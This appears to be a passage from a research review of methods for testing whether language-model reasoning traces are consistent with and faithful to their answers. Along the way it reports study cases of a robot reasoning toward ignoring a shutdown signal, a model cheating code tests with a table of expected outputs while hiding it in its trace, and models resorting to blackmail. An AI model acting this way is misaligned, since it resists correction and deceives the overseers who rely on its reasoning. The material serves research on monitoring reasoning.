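The board-only control measures how often the decoder would predict the move without the explanation. The explanation-only control tests whether the decoder can predict the move from the text alone. The control that uses an explanation from another puzzle tests whether any chess-sounding prose helps, and here it did not.

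For Llama, the percentages correspond to about 102 of 150 moves recovered from unmasked explanations, 11 from strictly masked ones and 7 from the board alone. The strictly masked explanations therefore added about four moves, and Parfenova's interval for that difference includes zero.

Unreadable output makes the comparison even less certain. The program could extract a move from 51 per cent of Llama's board-only attempts, 44 per cent of its strictly masked attempts and 88 per cent of its unmasked attempts, and the rest counted as failures. Among the readable outputs, Llama recovered 9, 17 and 78 per cent of the moves respectively. Removing the move names still has a large effect when only these outputs are counted, but the gain from the masked text depends on even fewer cases.

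### Why leakage inflates the score

If an explanation reads "Kc2 is strong, so I play Kc2", any reader can recover the move, although the text gives no reason for it. This answer leakage inflates recoverability because the reader can copy the answer instead of inferring it.

Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, identified two situations in which an observer's success is misleading: the explanation restates the output, or the observer could have predicted the output from the input alone. Their score corrects for both. For example $i$, let $s_i$ be 1 if the observer predicts the model's output correctly from the input and the explanation together, and let $b_i$ be 1 if it does so from the input alone. An explanation counts as leaking ($k_i = 1$) if the observer can predict the output from the explanation alone. With $n_1$ leaking and $n_0$ non-leaking explanations,

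$$\text{LAS} = \frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{1}{n_0}\sum_{i:\,k_i=0}(s_i - b_i) + \frac{1}{n_1}\sum_{i:\,k_i=1}(s_i - b_i)\right]$$

Subtracting $b_i$ removes the observer's own guesses. Averaging the two groups equally stops the larger one from dominating. This matters because leakage is common in good explanations too. Hase and colleagues estimated that human-written explanations leaked the answer about 85 per cent of the time in one dataset and 97 per cent in another, and the researchers do not consider leakage a fault.

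In the chess controls, Llama never recovered a move from the explanation alone, so all of those explanations count as non-leaking. The adjusted score is therefore 7.3 minus 4.7, or 2.6 percentage points, compared with 68 per cent with the unmasked text.

Masking is difficult in chess because the reasons for a move consist largely of moves and squares. Parfenova's strict mask leaves in words such as "promotion", which is enough to identify the move if only one pawn is a step from promoting. In an audit of 60 explanations masked this way, 56.7 per cent still contained cues. The maximal mask removes every cue the audit looks for, including all square names, but it can also remove the substance of a good argument, so a low score could mean either that the explanation was poor or that the mask deleted the useful part.

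Leakage also dominates some tests outside chess. In *Reasoning that Travels*, Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave models a question with progressively longer portions of another model's trace and made them answer immediately. On problems from the AIME mathematics competition, 94.5 per cent of the models' first correct answers came at or after the point where the trace stated the answer. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, 64.4 per cent came before that point, partly because the models already knew some of the answers.

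The result also depends on whether the reader may continue reasoning. When Cheng and colleagues allowed this on AIME, 88 per cent of first correct answers came before the trace stated the answer, so a partial trace can be useful. But letting the reader continue makes for a poor consistency test, because the reader may supply a conclusion that the trace never reached.

A reader's own knowledge can also hide disagreement. In *Beg to Differ*, Ovalle, Ross and colleagues (2025) removed the final answer from traces written for multiple-choice questions on history, politics and similar subjects, then asked Llama-4-Scout which option the reasoning supported. Across six models, Llama's choice differed from the original model's answer in 0.9 to 3.1 per cent of English cases and 8.5 to 13.3 per cent of Korean ones. A reader that knows the history can choose the right option even if the trace doesn't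 support it.

These rates may also be too low because they seem to leave out inconclusive traces. Ovalle and colleagues define a trace as inconsistent if it supports a different answer or is inconclusive, but their automatic evaluation kept only cases where the reader chose one of the four options.

Leakage may matter less when the aim is only to rank different models. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, measured how well weaker models could use partial traces from 12 reasoning models. They repeated the scoring using only the text before the correct answer first appeared, and the two rankings had an average correlation of 0.84. But fine-tuning can change how early or how often a model states its answer, and a before-and-after comparison would then mix that change with any change in the reasoning.

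### Testing before and after fine-tuning

Parfenova's study involved no fine-tuning, so its results do not show how training affects recoverability. To find out, researchers could save the model before and after training, collect traces from both versions on the same positions, and apply the same mask and decoder to each. The decoder must stay fixed and should preferably be a different model from the one under test.

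The board-only control is essential because training changes the moves. Suppose the decoder recovers 12 per cent of the original model's moves with the masked trace and 5 per cent from the board alone. After training, the model plays more of the obvious good moves, and the figures rise to 30 and 28 per cent. The decoder's recovery rate with the trace has more than doubled, but the trace's contribution has fallen from 7 percentage points to 2.

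Detecting such small differences requires a large sample. A study would need about 1,000 independent explanations in each condition to have the conventional 80 per cent chance of distinguishing a recovery rate of 5 per cent from one of 8 per cent. Parfenova's controls had about 150 explanations, from only 50 puzzles.

Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, ran a similar test on models they had trained themselves. They trained each of three small base models on school arithmetic problems in two ways, with SFT on worked solutions and with outcome-only reinforcement learning, using five random seeds for each. Three other small models then read the first 0 to 90 per cent of each trace, without seeing the question, and guessed the answer. A guess counted as correct if it matched the trained model's answer, even if that answer was wrong.

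Readers found the answer less often from the reinforcement-learning traces than from the SFT traces for Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-3-1B, even when Sullivan and Koller compared checkpoints with similar accuracy. Qwen2.5-1.5B showed almost no difference. Sullivan and Koller attribute this to Qwen already being able to solve many of the problems, so that it mainly needed to learn to stop after answering. The other two models had to learn new behaviour, and their use of language drifted as they did so.

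Hiding the question prevents the readers from solving the problem independently, which is a real advantage over showing it. But cutting a trace at a fixed percentage does not mask the answer. If SFT teaches a model to state the total slightly earlier, its traces will look easier to follow even if the reasoning is no clearer. Masking the total wherever it appears would separate these explanations. (The Sufficiency of Reasoning measure from Yu and colleagues does delete the answer, and compares a reader's guesses with and without the question.)

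### Scanning transcripts for a mismatch

Santano gives an LLM judge, Claude Opus 4.6, the question, the trace and the answer together, and asks it to classify each transcript. If there is no answer, the judge marks the transcript as not applicable. Otherwise it checks for six subtypes of inconsistency in the order below and assigns the first that fits.

| Subtype | What the scanner looks for |
|---|---|
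| Absent reasoning | the text only restates the question or makes general remarks |
| Contradictory reasoning | the trace argues for incompatible conclusions |
| Apparent confusion | the trace is incoherent and builds towards no conclusion |
| Reasoning reversal | the trace concludes one thing and the answer commits to another |
| Reasoning abandonment | the trace raises specific considerations that the answer ignores |
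| Perfunctory reasoning | the trace is too thin to have plausibly produced the answer |

Only reversal and abandonment are mismatches between the trace and the answer. Contradiction and confusion are faults within the trace. Absent or perfunctory reasoning leaves little to compare with the answer. A single "inconsistency rate" therefore combines several problems, much as the chess scores combine contradictions with missing win rates.

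To test the scanner, Santano built a benchmark of 60 transcripts from an evaluation of behaviours such as power-seeking and resisting shutdown. DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote the originals. Santano left 15 consistent ones unchanged and altered 32 to introduce a particular inconsistency. The rest were borderline or not applicable. In one altered transcript, a warehouse robot reasons that it should ignore a shutdown signal, but Santano changed its answer to "I must shut down now."

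The scanner's overall precision was 0.96 and its recall 0.71, so it raised few false alarms but missed nearly three in ten of the cases it should have found. Because there were so few altered transcripts, the margin of error on the recall is about 15 points either way. The scanner did best on reversals and on perfunctory or absent reasoning, but it correctly labelled none of the five examples of contradictory reasoning. Claude Haiku 4.5, with the same instructions, had a precision of 0.73 and a recall of 0.63.

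Santano then scanned new transcripts from DeepSeek V4 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro and gpt-oss-120b, the three models out of four that returned some reasoning. On open-ended moral questions, the scanner flagged about 1 per cent of transcripts from DeepSeek and Gemini and 10 per cent from gpt-oss-120b. On multiple-choice questions in which a model had to identify which stage of its development a text came from, the rates were 15 per cent for DeepSeek, 26 per cent for Gemini and 7 per cent for gpt-oss-120b. No model was the most consistent on every task.

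Many of the flags mark reasoning that is perfunctory or absent, rather than reasoning that contradicts the answer. Gemini's 26 per cent came mostly from perfunctory reasoning, which may only reflect how short its summaries are. Most of DeepSeek's flags on questions about its own ability to influence people were for absent reasoning, and in the printed example the trace is empty.

A flagged answer from gpt-oss-120b also shows how much depends on judgement. The model was asked whether to speed up drilling that might kill organisms. In its trace, it considered offering general remarks about ethics but finally decided on a brief refusal, which it then gave. The scanner labelled this abandonment because the answer lacked the general remarks, although the answer did exactly what the last sentence of the trace proposed.

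In the clearest mismatch, Gemini's summary first suggests that some computer code came from pretraining, then concludes that it came from evaluation, but the model still answered "pretraining".

### Combining alignment with agreement across samples

RACE, short for Reasoning and Answer Consistency Evaluation, uses consistency for a different purpose. Wang, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Joint Evaluation of Answer and Reasoning Consistency for Hallucination Detection*, designed it to predict whether an answer contains a factual error. The model answers each question once in its most probable way and five more times with some randomness. A smaller model then condenses each trace to the steps that lead to its answer, and RACE adds four scores:

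$$S_{\text{RACE}} = S_{AA} + S_{CA} + S_{CC} + S_{Coh}$$

$S_{AA}$ rises when the sampled answers differ in meaning, and $S_{CC}$ rises when the reasoning in one sample contradicts the main reasoning. $S_{CA}$, which measures alignment between reasoning and answers, rises when the main reasoning makes the sampled answers hard to predict. $S_{Coh}$ is the share of names and other entities in the full trace that the condensed version leaves out, a rough sign of speculation. A high total suggests an error.

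Wang and colleagues evaluated the scores by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen right one (50 per cent is no better than guessing). On HotpotQA, a test whose questions require several facts, RACE scored between 78 and 81 across five reasoning models. Disagreement among the reasoning samples alone scored 75 to 80, and reasoning–answer alignment alone scored 67 to 69. Removing alignment from the total lowered RACE's AUROC by less than one point. Most of RACE's success therefore comes from agreement across samples, the other sense of "consistency".

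Its alignment score is also a weak test of whether a particular answer matches its trace. The score compares the main reasoning with the sampled answers, not with the answer that followed that reasoning. The condensing model is also given each trace's answer and has learned to extract the steps that support it. If a long trace reached a conclusion opposite to its answer, the condensed version could omit the sentence that showed the mismatch.

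### What each method misses

The table sets out what should happen in four kinds of case, judging by how each method works.

| Trace and answer | Masked recoverability | Santano's scanner | RACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argues for one answer, gives another | fails | flags a reversal | may miss it if every sample does the same |
| States the answer with no reason | fails once the answer is masked | may flag it as perfunctory | may miss it |
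| Gives vague reasons that would suit many answers | usually fails | may accept it | may miss it |
| Argues convincingly for a wrong answer | passes | passes | flags it if the samples vary |

Recoverability is the strictest test for vague reasoning, because the decoder has to choose an answer without a hint. It is also the most likely to reject good reasoning, either because the mask removed too much or because the decoder was too weak to follow it. A failure does not show what went wrong, so researchers still need to read some of the traces.

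The scanner can at least distinguish a reversal from an empty trace. But it is given the answer before it judges the reasoning, and a vague trace is easy to connect to a known answer. If a fine-tuned model has begun to write generic prose, the scanner could therefore show little change while masked recoverability falls sharply. RACE could even improve if training makes the model repeat the same answer more reliably, whatever its traces contain.

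## How can one test whether the answer depends on the reasoning?

To test whether a model's answer depends on its reasoning trace, researchers change or remove part of the trace and have the model answer again. A reader can judge from the text alone whether the trace logically leads to the answer, but not whether it influenced the answer.

### Four ways to interfere with a trace

Most current tests go back to Lanham and colleagues, who tried four interventions on a 175-billion-parameter assistant model. They intended each intervention to rule out one way a trace could be unfaithful, and did not regard any of them as proof that a trace is faithful.

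| Test | What the experimenters do | What they hope to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Truncation | cut the trace after each sentence and ask for an answer | the model had settled on its answer before it finished the trace |
| Inserted mistake | replace one sentence with a wrong version and let the model continue | the model ignores what it has written |
| Paraphrase | have another model reword the start of the trace, then let the original model continue | the wording carries information that a reader can't see |
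| Filler | replace the whole trace with rows of dots | the benefit comes from extra computation, whatever the trace contains |

When a test truncates the reasoning or inserts a mistake into it, the score is roughly the share of those changes that alter the answer, averaged over all positions in the trace. Lanham and colleagues used eight multiple-choice question sets, and the results for five of them show how much the scores vary.

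| Question set | Truncation score | Mistake score | Accuracy without a trace | Accuracy with a trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
| HellaSwag (text completion) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71% | 66% |
| OpenBookQA (science) | 0.07 | 0.15 | 82% | 84% |
| ARC Easy (science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

An answer can depend on the reasoning trace even when the trace barely improves accuracy. On LogiQA, the model often changed its answer as the trace went on, but its accuracy rose by only one point, so corrections must have only slightly outnumbered new errors.

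The mistake scores are higher than the truncation scores in every row. Chance may account for part of the gap, because the model writes a new continuation after each planted mistake, and a new continuation can lead to a different answer even without a mistake. Regenerating the rest of the trace without planting a mistake would show how often that happens. If the answer doesn't change, the model may have ignored the mistake, or it may have noticed and corrected it, which it could only do by using the trace.

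The paraphrase test checks whether the wording of the reasoning contains a hidden code, so an unchanged answer is the good result. The model that did the rewording did not see the question, so it could not improve the argument. It reworded only the beginning because the last sentences usually state the answer. Accuracy hardly changed, which makes a hidden code unlikely.

The tests don't all measure the same thing. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, trained three models to prefer traces that scored well on one of the four tests, then scored the trained models on the other three. The other scores rose in 45 of 72 comparisons on OpenBookQA and 51 of 72 on LogiQA. Training on the mistake test lowered the paraphrase score in 8 of 12 cases, perhaps because a model that reacts more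 strongly to changes in its trace also reacts to harmless ones. When several scores improved together, the trace usually agreed better with the answer too, so the tests seem partly to measure ordinary consistency between the two.

### Content or mere presence

A model performs computation at every token it reads or writes, so a longer trace gives it more computation for working out an answer, even if the words are irrelevant. Truncating the trace removes both the content and the extra computation, so it can't separate their effects, whereas replacing the trace with filler of the same length removes only the content.

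Suppose a model answers 30 per cent of questions correctly with no reasoning trace, 60 per cent with a string of dots as long as the trace, and 90 per cent with the trace itself. Half of the 60-point gain comes from what the trace says. If the dots had also reached 90 per cent, accuracy would give no evidence that the content of the trace mattered.

Lanham and colleagues found that filler dots gave no benefit at any length and caused slight losses on some question sets. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) found that filler did help two much larger open models. On small systems of equations, it raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 31 to 61 per cent and Kimi K2's from 18 to 36 per cent. Counting sequences and the alphabet worked about as well as dots on the task where all three were compared, but scrambled versions helped less. Qwen 3 480B improved slightly on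 one task but not on another, so researchers need to run the filler control on each model they test.

The model had come to use the positions of the dots for computation. Brauer and colleagues could read intermediate results from its internal state at those positions. When they copied that state from one addition question into another, the model gave the first question's answer 13 per cent of the time. Removing the dots lowers accuracy, so a truncation test alone would have made them look like useful reasoning.

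Training can also produce traces that accompany correct answers without explaining them. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) reports on models trained on traces swapped between unrelated problems. They correctly answered 82 per cent of problems of familiar kinds, although they never wrote a valid trace. The paper adds that an invalid trace does not rule out useful internal reasoning.

In an early study, *On the Impact of Fine-Tuning on Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lobo, Agarwal and Lakkaraju (2024) used three of the four tests to compare models before and after fine-tuning. After they fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on medical or common-sense questions with bare answers, it generally gave the same answer more often when they cut its trace short. GPT-4's results changed little. One trace from a fine-tuned Llama model repeats at each step that the patient's eye trouble is serious and needs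 immediate attention. Cutting a trace like that short removes only repetition, so the answer would stay the same even if the model had learned nothing about medicine.

### Causal Importance of Reasoning

Yu and colleagues developed a continuous score for truncation tests, Causal Importance of Reasoning (CIR), and tracked it during outcome-only reinforcement learning. CIR uses the probability of the answer, so it can detect a drop in confidence even when the answer stays the same.

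Take a question $q$, a trace of $T$ tokens and the model's answer $y$. Let $p_k$ be the probability the model gives to $y$ when it has only the first $k$ tokens of the trace, and $p_T$ the probability with the full trace. Then

$$\text{CIR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} \text{JS}\big(\text{Bernoulli}(p_k)\,\|\,\text{Bernoulli}(p_T)\big)$$

A Bernoulli distribution has two outcomes, which here are "this answer" and "any other answer". JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions are. For two probabilities $a$ and $b$ it works out as

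$$\text{JS} = H\!\left(\tfrac{a+b}{2}\right) - \tfrac{1}{2}\big(H(a) + H(b)\big), \quad H(p) = -p\ln p - (1-p)\ln(1-p)$$

It is 0 when the probabilities are equal and at most $\ln 2$, or about 0.69.

Here is a trace cut at four points, with the model becoming confident only towards the end:

| Share of the trace kept | Probability of the answer | Divergence from 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.1 | 0.368 |
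| 50% | 0.1 | 0.368 |
| 75% | 0.5 | 0.102 |
| 100% | 0.9 | 0 |

The four divergences add up to 0.838, so CIR is about 0.21. If the probability had been 0.9 at every cut, CIR would be 0. (With base-2 logarithms the first result would be 0.30, so scores are comparable only when they use the same base.)

CIR also depends on when the decisive step comes. If the probability jumps from 0.1 to 0.9 between the first and second cuts, CIR is 0.09. If the same jump comes between the third and fourth, CIR is 0.28. A model could therefore raise its score by padding the trace before the decisive step, and it would lower its score by checking the answer afterwards, even though the step changes the probability by the same amount in each case. The divergence is also symmetric, so a trace that lowers the model's confidence in its eventual answer counts as much as one that raises it.

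*LIFT* (2025) instead measures the effect of truncation by the drop in the answer's log-probability. A fall in probability from 0.9 to 0.1 scores 2.2 on that scale, and a fall from 0.9 to 0.001 scores 6.8. The corresponding divergences are 0.37 and 0.52. A few answers that were almost impossible without the trace can therefore dominate an average of log-probability drops, but not CIR.

### Sufficiency of Reasoning

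Yu and colleagues pair CIR with Sufficiency of Reasoning (SR), which is about the reader and not the model. A program deletes every exact copy of the answer from the trace, leaving $t'$. A verifier model, gpt-4o-mini, then follows the reasoning to an answer twice, once with the question and once without:

$$\text{SR} = \mathbf{1}\left[\hat{y}(q, t') = \hat{y}(t')\right]$$

SR is 1 if the two answers match and 0 if they differ. They should match if the trace contains everything needed, because the question would then add nothing. Replacing the verifier with gpt-4.1-mini gave almost the same scores, with a correlation of 0.97.

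SR compares two answers from the verifier and doesn't use the tested model's own answer. If a trace leads clearly to 22 but the model answers 24, the verifier can still reach 22 both times, giving an SR of 1. SR therefore doesn't measure whether the trace and the model's answer are consistent, although a high SR makes consistency easier to check.

The formula also leaves unclear how to score a trace when the verifier replies "no answer found" both times, as it is instructed to do if it can't answer. The two replies would match, so an empty trace would get full marks. But Yu and colleagues report scores near 0 for vague traces, so either the verifier often solved the problem itself once it saw the question, or the scoring program treats that reply as a failure.

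### What outcome-only training did to 40 tasks

For the main experiment, Yu and colleagues chose 40 tasks from ReasoningGym, a collection of automatically scored puzzles, including matrix rotation, small sudokus, ciphers and geometry. They used GRPO to train an instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-3B separately on each task, with 20,000 examples.

CIR fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and SR on 17. Neither measure fell on most tasks, but better answers did not guarantee better reasoning. CIR ended below 0.1 on 18 tasks. Tasks with high initial scores tended to have high final scores, with a rank correlation of 0.62 for SR and 0.40 for CIR.

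Changes in SR were related to how much accuracy improved. SR fell on 63 per cent of the tasks where accuracy rose by less than 50 percentage points. That figure would fit 17 tasks out of 27, which would mean that SR fell only on tasks with these smaller gains. Changes in CIR had no clear relation to changes in accuracy.

On the matrix-manipulation task, accuracy improved while the trace became shorter, giving only a plan. A typical trace lists the operations the model will perform (remove a column, replace the eights, mirror the matrix) without writing out any intermediate matrix. On the geometry task, the trained model wrote out slopes, line equations and the point where the lines met, and both scores rose.

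In the most informative control, Yu and colleagues trained a second set of models on the same tasks and had them answer immediately, without a trace. On tasks where CIR and SR had both ended below 0.15, the models with a trace were on average 5.3 percentage points less accurate than those without. On the other tasks, they were 18 points more accurate. Where both scores were low, then, the model could learn the task about as well without writing any reasoning, so the low scores did not merely reflect a strange reaction to truncated text.

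Results for other models were similar, with some variation. Qwen2.5-1.5B ended with low scores on most tasks, while the 7B version ended with high SR on more of them. Some of Llama 3.2-3B's traces were nearly empty. After training, its entire trace on the logic puzzle futoshiki was "reasoning process here", the placeholder from the prompt.

In one clear counterexample, on the hardest problems in the MATH dataset, outcome-only training of the same kind raised accuracy from 0.11 to 0.56, CIR from 0.23 to 0.51 and SR from 0.23 to 0.42. Yu and colleagues suggest that training improves the reasoning when the model needs that reasoning to succeed.

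The paper's printed example from this run is less reassuring. The problem is to find the area between the lines $y = |x|$ and $y = -|x| + 3$, which enclose a square of area 4.5. The trained model's trace describes a triangle with corners at (−3, 3), (3, 3) and (1.5, 1.5), and computes its area as half of 6 × 1.5, which is 4.5. The answer is right and agrees with the trace, but the shape is wrong. This is a real case of errors cancelling, as they did in the shopping sum. CIR and SR both improved in this run, but neither measures whether the reasoning is valid.

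### Two remedies

Yu and colleagues first tried adding a small amount of supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. They picked eight tasks where both scores had ended near 0 and collected step-by-step solutions from a stronger model, o3-mini. They then trained the smaller model to imitate the reasoning in these solutions but not the final answers.

| Expert traces used in SFT | CIR after reinforcement learning | SR after reinforcement learning |
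|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 0.05 | below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | about 0.18 to 0.28 | about 0.45 to 0.5 |
| 64 | about 0.4 | about 0.65 |
| 512 | about 0.4 | about 0.75 |

Accuracy levelled off at about 0.3 without expert traces and reached roughly 0.5 to 0.63 by the end with the larger amounts of them. Because the tasks were chosen for their low scores, some improvement was likely by chance, but a rise in SR from below 0.1 to 0.75 was not.

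This seems to conflict with the chess results, where consistency fell despite 10,000 SFT examples. The measures differ, but it may matter more that the expert traces helped the puzzle model find answers, while Kim and colleagues' chess template hardly improved the moves. Rewarding answers therefore also reinforced the puzzle model's use of the traces. When a trace doesn't help a model answer, the trace can deteriorate without reducing the reward.

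The other remedy needs no expert. It adds one of the two scores to the reward for the answer:

$$r = r_{\text{outcome}} + \alpha\,\text{SR} \quad \text{or} \quad r = r_{\text{outcome}} + \beta\,\text{CIR}$$

To save computation, the program calculated CIR at ten points in each trace instead of at every token. Weights of 1.0 worked best. Rewarding either score generally raised the other. Final accuracy stayed close to that of outcome-only training, including in three further runs with the CIR reward. On tasks the model almost never solved at first, the extra reward did not reliably help it find answers.

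A model could earn the SR reward by copying the question into its trace. Yu and colleagues therefore rescored the traces after deleting paraphrases of the question, and the gains remained. The traces also contained more intermediate steps and calculations, according to an LLM judge.

Traces with more calculation did not always have better calculation. In one task, the model must find the smallest number of swaps needed to make a string of ones and zeros alternate. A model trained with the SR reward counted ten swaps for each of two patterns and concluded that the minimum was −1 because both patterns needed the same number. A model trained with the CIR reward filled two lists with three-digit numbers that had no visible source, and answered 557. Unlike a vague plan, both traces are concrete and end in a definite answer, but neither shows how to solve the problem.

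### Reasoning as a route for information

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (Jia, Benton and Easley, 2026) treats a response as three parts: the prompt $P$, the trace $C$ and the answer $A$. Information can reach the answer through the trace ($P \to C \to A$) or directly from the prompt ($P \to A$). The paper requires a faithful trace to have three properties.

- *Sufficient*: the trace determines the answer. In symbols, the remaining uncertainty $H(A \mid C)$ is low.
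- *Complete*: once the trace is known, the prompt adds almost nothing, so $I(P; A \mid C) \approx 0$.
- *Necessary*: changing the trace changes the answer (dependence).

SR compares a reader's answer with and without the question, so despite its name it corresponds most closely to what Yu and colleagues call completeness. CIR corresponds to what they call necessity.

The prompt for the shopping sum might also include a note that reads "answer: 24". If the trace reaches 22 but the model answers 24, the trace is incomplete, because a reader needs the note to predict the answer. But if the model invents steps that lead to 24 and copies its answer from the last one, all three conditions can hold even though the trace leaves out the note, which is the real reason for the answer. The three conditions may therefore be necessary for faithfulness, but they don't guarantee it.

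Jia and colleagues measure completeness and necessity in two ways. The first blocks the model's access to the prompt or the trace while it answers, and compares the resulting probabilities with the normal ones. The second uses gradients to measure how sensitive the answer is to a tiny change in each token. The trace's share of this sensitivity is the necessity score, and the prompt's share indicates a shortcut.

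One check of the measures compared two models on science questions where adding a hint had changed the answer. According to four LLM judges, Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint's influence in 89.4 per cent of its traces and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B in 54.3 per cent. The sufficiency score and both gradient scores correctly ranked Qwen3-8B as more faithful, but the necessity score based on blocking the trace reversed the order.

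That failure matters here because blocking the whole trace is nearly the same as truncating it to nothing. Jia and colleagues conclude that the measure is biased. This is possibly because the hint remains in the prompt when the trace is removed, so a model that openly mentioned the hint in its trace still gives the same answer, and an honest trace looks unnecessary. But there were only two models to rank, and a random ranking would be right half the time, so the success of the gradient scores is also weak evidence.

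They then changed how the model learns instead of what it is rewarded for. In their most consistent method, only the trace's tokens contribute directly to updating the model's parameters. In one experiment, a model had to repair faulty code but could pass the visible tests by storing their expected outputs in a table. With ordinary training, the model often cheated this way and almost never revealed it in the trace. With the modified update, it still cheated, but the table usually appeared in the trace too.

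The same method also worked when the training data contained no hints. Qwen2.5-7B, trained this way on ordinary mathematics problems, followed wrong hints about as often as a normally trained copy. But it mentioned the hint in about 90 per cent of the traces where it followed one, while the normally trained copy became less open about hints as training went on. More information passed through the trace, but the reasoning was not necessarily better.

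### When the model doesn't need to reason

Lanham and colleagues' model was right 96 per cent of the time on ARC Easy, with or without a trace. The trace could hardly have changed many answers, so the truncation score of 0.02 is weak evidence of the trace's quality.

Lanham and colleagues' tests on addition show the same effect more directly. The model was more likely to give the same answer with and without a trace when it had fewer numbers to add, and larger models did so more often than smaller ones. On seven of the eight question sets, a 13-billion-parameter model also changed its answer after reasoning more often than the 175-billion-parameter model. Lanham and colleagues describe the larger model's reasoning as less faithful. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (2024) objects that this treats reliance on the trace as a stand-in for faithfulness. The larger model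 may simply have been better at answering without a trace.

The same paper points out that a model biased toward option A will also give the same answer with and without its trace. To correct for this, it measures how often the model picks the same letter when the options are reordered and there is no trace.

A model that has memorised an answer also depends less on its stated reasoning. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) finds that larger models depend less on their reasoning traces and recover better when the traces are damaged, but its results don't show whether these models reason better internally or have seen the questions before.

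Comparisons before and after fine-tuning are harder to interpret because fine-tuning is supposed to make the model better at the task. If a chess model learns to find the best move without a trace, its answer will depend less on its trace, even if the trace is no worse than before. A fairer comparison uses questions that both versions get wrong without a trace and right with one. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) meets part of this condition by testing only traces that end in a correct answer. In a before-and-after study, this filter would select different questions for each version, so researchers would also have to limit the comparison to questions that both versions answer correctly.

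Low dependence on the reasoning matters to anyone who audits a model by reading its traces, even if the cause is harmless. If the model would give the same answer whatever it wrote, an error in the process that produced the answer may not appear in the text.

### Is a cut-off trace a fair test?

Cutting a trace short tests how the model responds to an interruption, which may differ from the role the trace plays when the model reasons without one. Models do not normally stop halfway through a calculation and give an answer. Lanham and colleagues cut traces at the ends of sentences, but CIR in its full form cuts after every token, sometimes in the middle of a number.

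Cutting off a trace can make CIR too high or too low. An odd, unfinished input may make the model less sure of any answer, which raises CIR even if the missing text was unimportant. Or the model may finish the calculation internally, which lowers CIR even though the model would normally have relied on the written steps. The multilingual study found that cutting off the last part of a trace disrupted answers less than inserting a wrong value there, and suggests that models may continue the inference internally after the cut. When the trace ended in a wrong value, the models often copied it.

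*LIFT* treats truncation as the safer of the two methods, because an inserted step can be unnatural or clash with the text around it. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) supports this concern. The researchers studied fictional scenarios in which models threaten to expose private information, and inserted sentences of doubt or ethical concern that might have deterred the threat. Sentences written by hand or taken from other traces had almost no effect. The effects were much larger when the researchers instead let the model continue from the same point many times and kept a continuation that expressed the intended thought, and for some kinds of sentence the threats disappeared.

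A model that ignores clumsily inserted text may therefore still depend on its own reasoning. The same problem could affect tests that plant mistakes in chess or arithmetic, although a changed number fits into a calculation more easily than moral doubts written by someone else fit into a plan. Kim and colleagues' test, which reorders the win rates in a chess trace, at least keeps the format the model learned.

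If a test removes a single step, the model may write it again. Macar and colleagues therefore resample until the idea stays out of the rest of the trace, and count the attempts. Statements of a plan were hard to remove, but removing them had a large effect. Statements about the model's own survival disappeared after about one to four attempts, and removing them made almost no difference to whether the model resorted to blackmail. In a test that deleted each sentence only once, all kinds of sentence had roughly equal measured importance.

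Resampling takes a lot of compute, with 100 continuations per sentence in that study. A check for truncation that takes less compute is to cut each trace just after it reaches its conclusion, so that only closing remarks are missing. The answer should stay the same, and if it changes, the interruption itself is disturbing the model. Comparing the size of this effect before and after fine-tuning is useful because outcome-only training also rewards a fixed format, and after hundreds of training steps in that format, a model may react more strongly to a trace that breaks it.

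## Does the same decline appear outside chess?

Consistency has also fallen after outcome-only reinforcement learning in school arithmetic and questions about pictures. Other studies report little change or an increase, but several of them measure something other than whether a trace agrees with its own answer. The study that seems to contradict the chess results most directly does not compare a model with an earlier version of itself.

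### School arithmetic

Kim and colleagues repeated their chess experiment on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic word problems. They used Qwen3-0.6B, which has less than a tenth of the parameters of their main chess models, and its Base version, which has not been trained to reason. They used SFT to train the models to follow a fixed format, then GRPO with a reward based on the final answer.

Consistency here is the share of problems where the answer matches the trace's conclusion. A second measure, step arithmetic, is the share of calculations in the trace that are correct, so "4 × 3 = 14" counts as an error.

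| Model and training | Accuracy | Step arithmetic | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, SFT only | 0.446 | 0.638 | 0.821 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, SFT + GRPO | 0.760 | 0.658 | 0.621 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, GRPO only | 0.760 | 0.681 | 0.647 |
| Qwen3-0.6B-Base, SFT only | 0.528 | 0.669 | 0.851 |
| Qwen3-0.6B-Base, SFT + GRPO | 0.721 | 0.618 | 0.731 |

Consistency fell by 20 points in the main model and 12 in the Base version, less than in any of the four chess models. According to the paper's abstract, outcome-only training also degraded the arithmetic within the steps, but this is true only of the Base version. In the main model, step arithmetic improved by two points, so the new mismatches must come from how the sums lead to the answer.

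After GRPO, the main model gave correct answers that disagreed with their traces on at least 13.9 per cent of the problems. It answered 76.0 per cent correctly and was inconsistent on 37.9 per cent, and these shares add up to 113.9 per cent. After SFT alone, the shares were 44.6 and 17.9 per cent, so there may have been no overlap.

As in chess, some failures may be traces with no conclusion the program could read. This possibility matters most for the model trained with GRPO alone, which never learned the format. Its score of 0.647 is also not evidence of a decline, because the table doesn't include the model's score before training.

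### Questions about pictures

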